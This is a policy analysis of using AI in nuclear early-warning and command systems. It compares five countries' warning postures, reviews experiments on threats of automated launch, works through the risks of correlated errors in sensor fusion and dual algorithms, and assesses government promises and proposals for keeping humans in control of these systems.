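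Horowitz's main thesis is that states confident in their second-strike capability take fewer risks with AI. Such states can wait, so they gain little from a fast but unreliable system, while a state that expects to lose its forces in the first strike may accept some unreliability in return for speed. Horowitz thinks this may explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks, while Russia has explored nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines and bombers. He suggests that North Korea "or even Pakistan" might be more tempted by automation.

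The Soviet Perimeter system supports the thesis. It was designed to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Brown and Lewis link it to Soviet fears of such an attack, and date its approval to 1974 and its deployment to 1985.

China is harder to explain, because for decades it had a small force that a larger power might have destroyed, yet it kept its warheads apart from its missiles and didn't rush to launch on warning. Doctrine, money and political control evidently matter too. Horowitz allows for some of this, since he expects autocrats who distrust their soldiers to be more willing to hand tasks to machines. He also says the link between confidence and automation remains to be tested.

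General O'Shaughnessy's wish to let missile detection run under human supervision also complicates the thesis, because it came from the United States, which should be among the most confident states. But he was talking about detection rather than launch, so his remark is only weak evidence against the thesis.

If Horowitz is right, a confident state may use AI only for surveillance and keep people in charge of every decision, yet still make a less confident rival fear for its forces and take dangerous risks. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* also predicts that governments will keep launch decisions in human hands, but warns that arms races, miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to choose war.

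### Five countries compared

*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the danger of a particular use of AI depends on what role people still play, whether the whole system would fail if the AI did, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The answers vary between countries because their warning systems, geography and forces differ.

| Country | Warning system | Flight time to plan for | Posture | Public position on AI in warning |
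|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Satellites and radars, long established | About 30 minutes for an ICBM, 12 to 15 for a nearby submarine's missile | Some forces ready within minutes | Cotton wanted AI to "accelerate" decisions that people make |
| Russia | Extensive radars, with a weaker record in satellites | Similar to the United States | Some forces ready within minutes | Plans for AI in its Moscow command centre, according to Hruby and Miller |
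| China | Newer and still expanding | About 30 minutes for an American ICBM, less for a submarine's missile | Warheads usually stored apart, but moving towards launch on warning | Little official detail |
| India | Radars, with no known missile warning satellites | 6 to 7 minutes between Delhi and Islamabad | Warheads usually stored apart, with a pledge not to use them first | Few public statements |
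| Pakistan | Radars, with no known missile warning satellites | 6 to 7 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi | No pledge against using nuclear weapons first | Few public statements |

When Russia's early warning satellites aren't working, it gets less than half the warning time that the United States does, because its ground radars can't see over the horizon. In 2017 it had no working infrared warning satellites. It has since launched new ones, but outsiders can't easily confirm how reliable they are. If Russia had to rely on radar alone, better radar software could help a great deal, but the software's errors would also be more dangerous because Russia would have no independent way to check what it reported.

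Faster processing could change China's nuclear posture more than any other country's. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is developing the ability to launch on warning, and in 2019 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system. If Chinese leaders fear that American sensors can find their launchers, they have a reason to launch on warning.

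A less alarming possibility is that China wants warning mainly so that its launchers can leave their garrisons in time, which would help them survive without firing. Chinese officials have said too little to settle which purpose matters more. Shen Yi of Fudan University warned about putting speed before verification in military AI generally, not in missile warning specifically.

McDonnell and colleagues think the United States, Russia and China will probably all explore nuclear uses of AI as each looks for an advantage. CNAS points out that this is happening while China expands its nuclear forces, so each country has to watch two rivals. A sensor network that the United States builds with Russia in mind may still alarm China.

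India and Pakistan have much less time. Their capitals are about 700 kilometres apart, and a missile on the most efficient path would cover that distance in six or seven minutes. On Blair's schedule, officers would still be trying to reach the leader when the missile landed. Even if AI saved three minutes, the briefing would end at about the moment of impact. Leaders who insisted on responding before impact would therefore also have to let commanders launch without asking them, or automate the response.

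A state with only minutes to respond to a missile can still decide to wait. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistani radars tracked it until it crashed, and Pakistan protested but didn't retaliate. That was one missile in peacetime, so it is weak evidence of how either country would react in a war. For India and Pakistan, making forces easier to hide and leaders easier to replace would probably help more than faster radar processing.

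### What if a rival threatens to automate?

A state that doubts its ability to retaliate might also want others to think it has handed the decision to retaliate to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether such threats work. They asked Britons to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there.

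Everyone first read an ambiguous warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons, then an explicit nuclear threat. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch a nuclear weapon automatically if Russia's early warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

The first study surveyed 800 members of the public. Of those who read the ambiguous warning, 35 per cent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent of those who read an explicit threat, automated or not. Support for crossing the line was 54 per cent after the ambiguous warning and 45 per cent after an explicit threat. People who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read the non-automated one, and 20 per cent of them strongly opposed crossing the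 line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group.

A second study, with about 1,060 people, left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on support for crossing the line.

The third study surveyed 117 Members of Parliament, who read both explicit threats in random order. On average, they put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the ambiguous warning, 38.5 per cent when Putin kept control and 39.1 per cent when the launch was automated. The last two figures aren't significantly different. But MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the launch was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about how a machine would behave, or thought that backing down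 would be easier to justify to voters.

The studies suggest that a state might gain some bargaining power by automating its nuclear launch, so there is reason to worry that a desperate state might try it. The evidence from politicians is modest, though, and comes from a hypothetical crisis with no real consequences. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Real leaders might not have that confirmation and could dismiss the threat as a bluff.

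The experiments provide much less evidence about AI that processes warning data, because no participant had to judge a doubtful track or decide whether to believe an alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz leave the effects of automating early warning to future research. A state gains nothing in bargaining from a track filter that its rivals don't know about, so the incentive they found applies to automated launch and not to every use of AI in the warning chain.

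In the automated scenario, a false detection by Russia's warning system could have triggered a nuclear launch. In the first study, members of the public rated the chance of accidental nuclear use more than 13 percentage points higher with automation than without it. MPs put the chance at 28.2 per cent with automation and 26.3 per cent without, which is not a significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have trusted governments to test such a system properly before switching it on.

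## Do existing safeguards and promises cover warning systems?

Supporters and critics of AI in missile warning mostly trust the same safeguards. Both want independent sensors to catch false warnings and governments to keep people in control. But software can make two sensors fail together, and most official promises cover the decision to launch, not the data behind it.

### When two sensors share one mistake

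Requiring two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack greatly reduces the risk of a false alarm, because both would have to be wrong at the same time. Suppose the satellites give a false attack warning on one day in 10,000, and so do the radars. If the causes are unrelated, the probabilities multiply, and both will give a false warning on the same day only once in 100 million days, or about 270,000 years.

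Now suppose the military adds a fusion model, a program that combines satellite and radar data into a single assessment. It is ten times as reliable as either sensor, and reports an attack that isn't there on only one day in 100,000. But when it does, the screen shows an attack that satellites and radars both seem to confirm. Such false warnings now come about once in 270 years, a thousand times as often as before. Better sensors would hardly change this, because nearly all of the false warnings come from the model.

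On these illustrative numbers, a fusion model would have to fail less than once in 100 million days to preserve the original protection. Engineers would need about 300 million test days without a failure to be confident of that, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for the track filter. They would have to simulate nearly all of those days, and if the simulation and the model shared a wrong assumption, the tests could miss it.

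Keeping the separate data available is much easier. If the model reports an attack while the satellites and radars each show nothing, an officer who looks at all three can see that something is wrong, as officers did in November 1979. But the experiments on automation bias suggest that not every officer would look.

NORAD's Pathfinder shows why militaries want to combine data anyway. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that it merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. The data used to stay in separate systems, so NORAD couldn't see the whole situation. Operators can now assess threats faster. Keeping the systems separate was inefficient, but it also helped stop an error in one from spreading to the others. Pathfinder can keep that protection if operators can still call up what a single sensor detected.

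Two sensors can also share an error even if nobody combines their data. One company may write the software for both and reuse some of the code, or train both programs on an archive with the same wrong labels. SciTec, for example, now works on both the satellite system and the radars. A developer can keep the two products separate, but the buyer has to ask for that and check.

### Would a second algorithm help?

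In War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp ask whether the United States should apply the two-sensor principle to software. Under a "dual algorithm" approach, two AI systems with different algorithms and training datasets would process the information. If one was unreliable, or an enemy had fooled it, the other might not make the same mistake.

The benefit of a second algorithm depends on how often both err at the same time. Suppose each gives a false attack warning on one day in 10,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will do so on one day in 100 million. But if the second algorithm repeats the first one's mistake one time in ten, they will agree on a false warning on one day in 100,000. That is a tenth as often as with one algorithm, but a thousand times as often as if their errors were unrelated.

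Some overlap is likely. Because there is so little data on attacks and new missiles, two teams would probably use many of the same recordings, or simulations based on the same intelligence about an enemy's plans. Researchers have also found that an input designed to fool one neural network often fools another, even when the two were trained on different data.

More importantly, both algorithms would assess the same sensor data, so the second could check the first one's analysis but not whether the data were real. The simulated attack of November 1979 could have triggered false alarms from any number of algorithms.

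Someone also has to decide what happens when the algorithms disagree. Suppose each misses 1 per cent of real attacks, again for unrelated reasons. If both must agree to raise an alarm, the pair will miss about 2 per cent. If either can raise the alarm, the pair will miss only one attack in 10,000 but will give twice as many false warnings as a single algorithm. A country that mainly fears missing an attack might choose the second rule, and its rivals would then have more false alarms to worry about. Or the system could show the crew the disagreement and let them examine the data, which avoids both problems but takes time.

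The best second algorithm may be the rule-based software that, according to Mishra and Reiner, missile warning systems already rely on. Written rules and a neural network tend to fail for different reasons, so they should share fewer errors than two neural networks. Keeping the rules running wouldn't solve false sensor data, but it would provide some of the benefit Scharre and Depp have in mind at little extra expense.

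### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly answered concerns about nuclear AI by promising to keep people in control. The table lists the main promises since 2022, as quoted in War on the Rocks, in Hays, and in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

| Promise | What people are to control | Does it reach data processing? |
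|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use | Possibly, because of "informing" |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Possibly, for the same reason |
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | No |
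| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution" of the president's decision | Not explicitly |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole | Yes, but the resolution isn't binding |

#### The meaning of "informing"

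The 2022 posture review is the hardest to interpret. The best argument that it covers warning is that, as Hays notes, it elsewhere lists "detection, warning, and attack characterization" as the first of five essential functions of NC3. It would be odd to call detection essential but not critical to informing the president.

But the word "critical" implies that some actions are not critical. An official could argue that sorting thousands of tracks a month is routine, and that the critical action comes when the NORAD commander judges whether the country is under attack. On that reading, the promise would allow software to discard tracks that nobody had looked at.

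Even if the promise does cover processing, it doesn't specify what the person has to do, so an operator who approves every alert within two seconds is still in the loop. Scharre and Depp ask whether someone could just deliver an algorithm's recommendation to the president, or would have to understand the data and form a judgement first. They also ask whether the person is there only in case the AI malfunctions or has to take part in the analysis.

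The 2022 wording on human control was still American policy in March 2025, when General Cotton repeated it to the Senate under a new administration, but it may not last. An administration can drop it without asking Congress, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon was planning to revise its guidance on using nuclear weapons, after a review led by Admiral Correll and the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby. The changes that officials previewed concerned smaller nuclear weapons and limited strikes, so it is unclear what will happen to the wording on human control.

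The promise also allows heavy use of AI. In March 2026 Correll said that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped it analyse and interpret large streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the remark as a sign of how widely AI has been adopted. The remark shows that Strategic Command sees no conflict between heavy use of AI and a human in the loop. But Correll was describing the whole command, which does plenty of intelligence and office work, so it doesn't show that AI is processing missile warnings.

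#### Promises made with other countries

The American, British and French wording comes from a working paper for a 2022 conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it, the three states promise human "control and involvement", which sounds stronger than having someone in the loop but is equally unclear about which actions are critical. The promise is political and not legally binding. In December 2025 the General Assembly took note of it as the long-standing policy of France and Britain, so at least those two appear to stand by it.

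Britain's own AI strategy offers a narrower guarantee, that nuclear weapons will stay under political control regardless of how Britain uses AI in its "strategic systems". This does not limit how much AI the government can use in warning systems.

The statement by Biden and Xi is also narrow. It would not apply if a president personally decided to use nuclear weapons after reading a warning that software had got wrong. AI Frontiers argues that the two leaders agreed easily because neither would ever have considered letting AI make the decision. That probably undervalues the statement a little, because China rarely makes nuclear commitments jointly with the United States, and Horowitz takes the agreement as evidence that the two countries share an interest in avoiding accidental war. The statement never became a treaty, and Biden has left office, but neither government appears to have renounced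 it.

#### What is in American law

Section 1638 is the only law in the table. In it, Congress declared that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress mentioned the functioning of weapons, the checks that show whether an order is genuine, and the human actions needed to carry out a president's decision. A lawyer might argue that reliable warning is also a nuclear safeguard, but Congress didn't mention it.

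The section is also weaker than it may sound, because the quoted wording doesn't prohibit any particular system or require anyone to test one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* points out that the section is a statement of policy, and that AI creates problems beyond the question of keeping a human in the loop.

Scharre and Depp favour putting human control into law so that a later administration couldn't abandon it without Congress. They suggest building on a law from the 1980s, when the United States was developing defences against nuclear missiles. Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" before such a system could act. A similar rule could require a named officer to approve any report that the country was under attack. That would cover more of the warning chain than section 1638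 does, though the officer might still be approving the software's assessment.

Later American laws have been more general. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the defence bill for 2026 would create a steering committee on advanced AI, which would have to consider whether people could override such AI by technical or other means. The bill became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*. The committee is meant to study military AI as a whole, so it could look at warning systems, but the description doesn't mention them specifically.

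The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for stronger rules in the next year's defense authorization act. That act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill when it was printed on 8 December 2026.

### The broadest promise has the weakest support

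The General Assembly went furthest in resolution 80/23, which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including any that use AI. Early warning is part of those systems. The Assembly also expressed concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and shorter times to respond, which are close to the critics' main worries about using AI to process warning data.

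The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Its First Committee had earlier approved the text by 115 votes to 8, also with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the eight opponents in the committee vote as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-weapon state voted against the final text or abstained.

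France and Britain had opposed a resolution that took note of their own policy. One possible reason is that the resolution covers the whole system, while their policy covers only "critical" actions. The resolution also seems to have lost votes because it dealt with nuclear weapons. A broader resolution on military AI passed in committee the same day by 166 to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

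The Assembly also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on human control and to tell other countries how they put them into practice. But it made telling other countries voluntary and "without prejudice to national security", so a government can withhold any detail it considers sensitive, which could include nearly every detail of a warning system.

In June 2026, governments and campaign groups met in Geneva to discuss military AI, the first such meeting under UN auspices (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). On 4 December, the 75 countries committed to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended its first review conference. They called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations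 against AI use*).

Hays wrote in January 2026 that no binding international agreement covers AI in nuclear decisions. The United States, China, Britain and France have all said that people should decide on nuclear use, so Hays's further claim that there are not "even shared norms" is slightly too strong. But the four countries haven't agreed on how much people should check what comes before that decision.

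### Proposals that reach the processing stage

Some newer proposals deal with the warning system itself. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, by Isabelle Williams (September 2026), argues that promises of human control are important but not enough, because leaders may still rely on AI to learn what is happening.

Williams wants all nuclear-armed states to carry out fail-safe reviews. These are periodic, independent and comprehensive reviews of how to protect nuclear weapons and related systems from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Williams thinks AI has weakened some assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

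A review of this kind could find errors that ordinary testing misses. In the earlier example, inspectors who tested the satellites and radars separately would pass both. A team that traced a false warning from the sensors to the president would find the fusion model in between, and could ask who would notice if it failed.

Finding reviewers may be the hard part. Williams points out that the people building the most advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI. A review needs both groups, and its members would need clearance to see the system. Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it needed more data scientists with AI expertise, so it and the review would be competing for the same people.

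The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes a risk assessment framework, a standard set of tests for any AI the United States wants to use in nuclear systems. Strategic Command would write it with the Defense Department's nuclear and policy offices, the department's research agency DARPA, and the agency that maintains American warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which makes decisions on modernising the nuclear arsenal and currently has no members dedicated to AI.

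The tests would cover AI's confident false statements, how operators use its output, and its resistance to attack. The memo recommends testing operators in conditions as close as possible to real use, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. This would partly fill the gap left by experiments on students and members of the public. The memo also recommends stricter oversight of warning and decision support than of software that models how warheads age.

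The framework has two weaknesses as a safeguard for warning systems. The first is that its first test was designed with language models in mind and doesn't suit a track filter, which makes no statements. A test for filters would have to measure missed missiles, false tracks, and how often the filter fails in the same cases as other software. The second weakness is that Strategic Command would help to write the rules, apply them, and use the systems that passed. It knows the work better than anyone, but it has reasons to want new software approved. An independent fail-safe review could check its judgement.

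Hays suggests that cleared users should be able to flag and correct an AI's output, with a record of every change. This could work well for false tracks, which crews see all the time, but it would be less useful for false attack warnings, because there would be hardly any to correct.

### Could rivals trust each other's promises?

Reviews and tests can make one country's system safer, but its rivals may never find out. Confidence-building measures are steps countries take to reduce the chance of accidental war. They are less formal than arms control treaties and can include sharing information, allowing observers, agreeing on rules of conduct and limiting military readiness. Horowitz thinks agreements on human involvement in early warning could interest even the United States and China.

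Horowitz distinguishes this from a pledge about launching. A launch pledge would rule out automated retaliation, but countries could still use AI to recognise patterns in their warning data as long as a person decided whether to fire. An agreement on warning would need to be more specific. For example, each side could promise that a trained officer would examine data from two separately processed sensors before reporting an attack to the country's leader.

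Neither side could easily verify such a promise. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't see from outside how much of a decision a program makes, and engineers could change the program after an inspection. Watching an officer at a screen wouldn't be enough either, because an officer who examines the data carefully may look much like one who always agrees with the computer. Horowitz acknowledges that a system's degree of autonomy isn't directly observable.

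Secrecy makes this worse, because a country that explained how its software recognises a missile might help an enemy fool it. Horowitz adds that sharing safety methods could make a rival's AI more reliable and therefore more effective, and American officials may be reluctant to help China in that way. Ideally, countries would share something like the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, which make it safer without making it more powerful. Horowitz says it is still unclear how that would work for AI.

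Better warning is a partial exception, because each side benefits if the other doesn't mistake a test for an attack. Countries can also share information about launches without revealing any software. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce launches of long-range missiles in advance, and each could check the announcements against its own sensors. Sharing the warning data itself has been harder. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where their officers would do this, but it never opened.

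Horowitz also proposes an autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement to prevent naval clashes. Countries would tell each other about the AI-enabled systems they had deployed, so that an accident was less likely to look like an attack. Horowitz expects this to work best in peacetime. He also expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be less willing to give up automatic launch, although these are the states whose promises would matter most.

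Cost is a weaker objection than secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that modernising American nuclear forces will cost at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years, or about $6.5 million an hour. The Space Force's false-track filter cost $5.4 million, less than an hour of that spending, and a second, independently trained filter might cost about the same. Keeping two processing chains separate for decades would cost much more, since each would need its own staff, tests and updates.

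Some safeguards also take time. If an officer has to compare two sets of data before reporting an attack, the president will have less time to respond to a real one. Hays nevertheless recommends putting resilience and backups ahead of speed.
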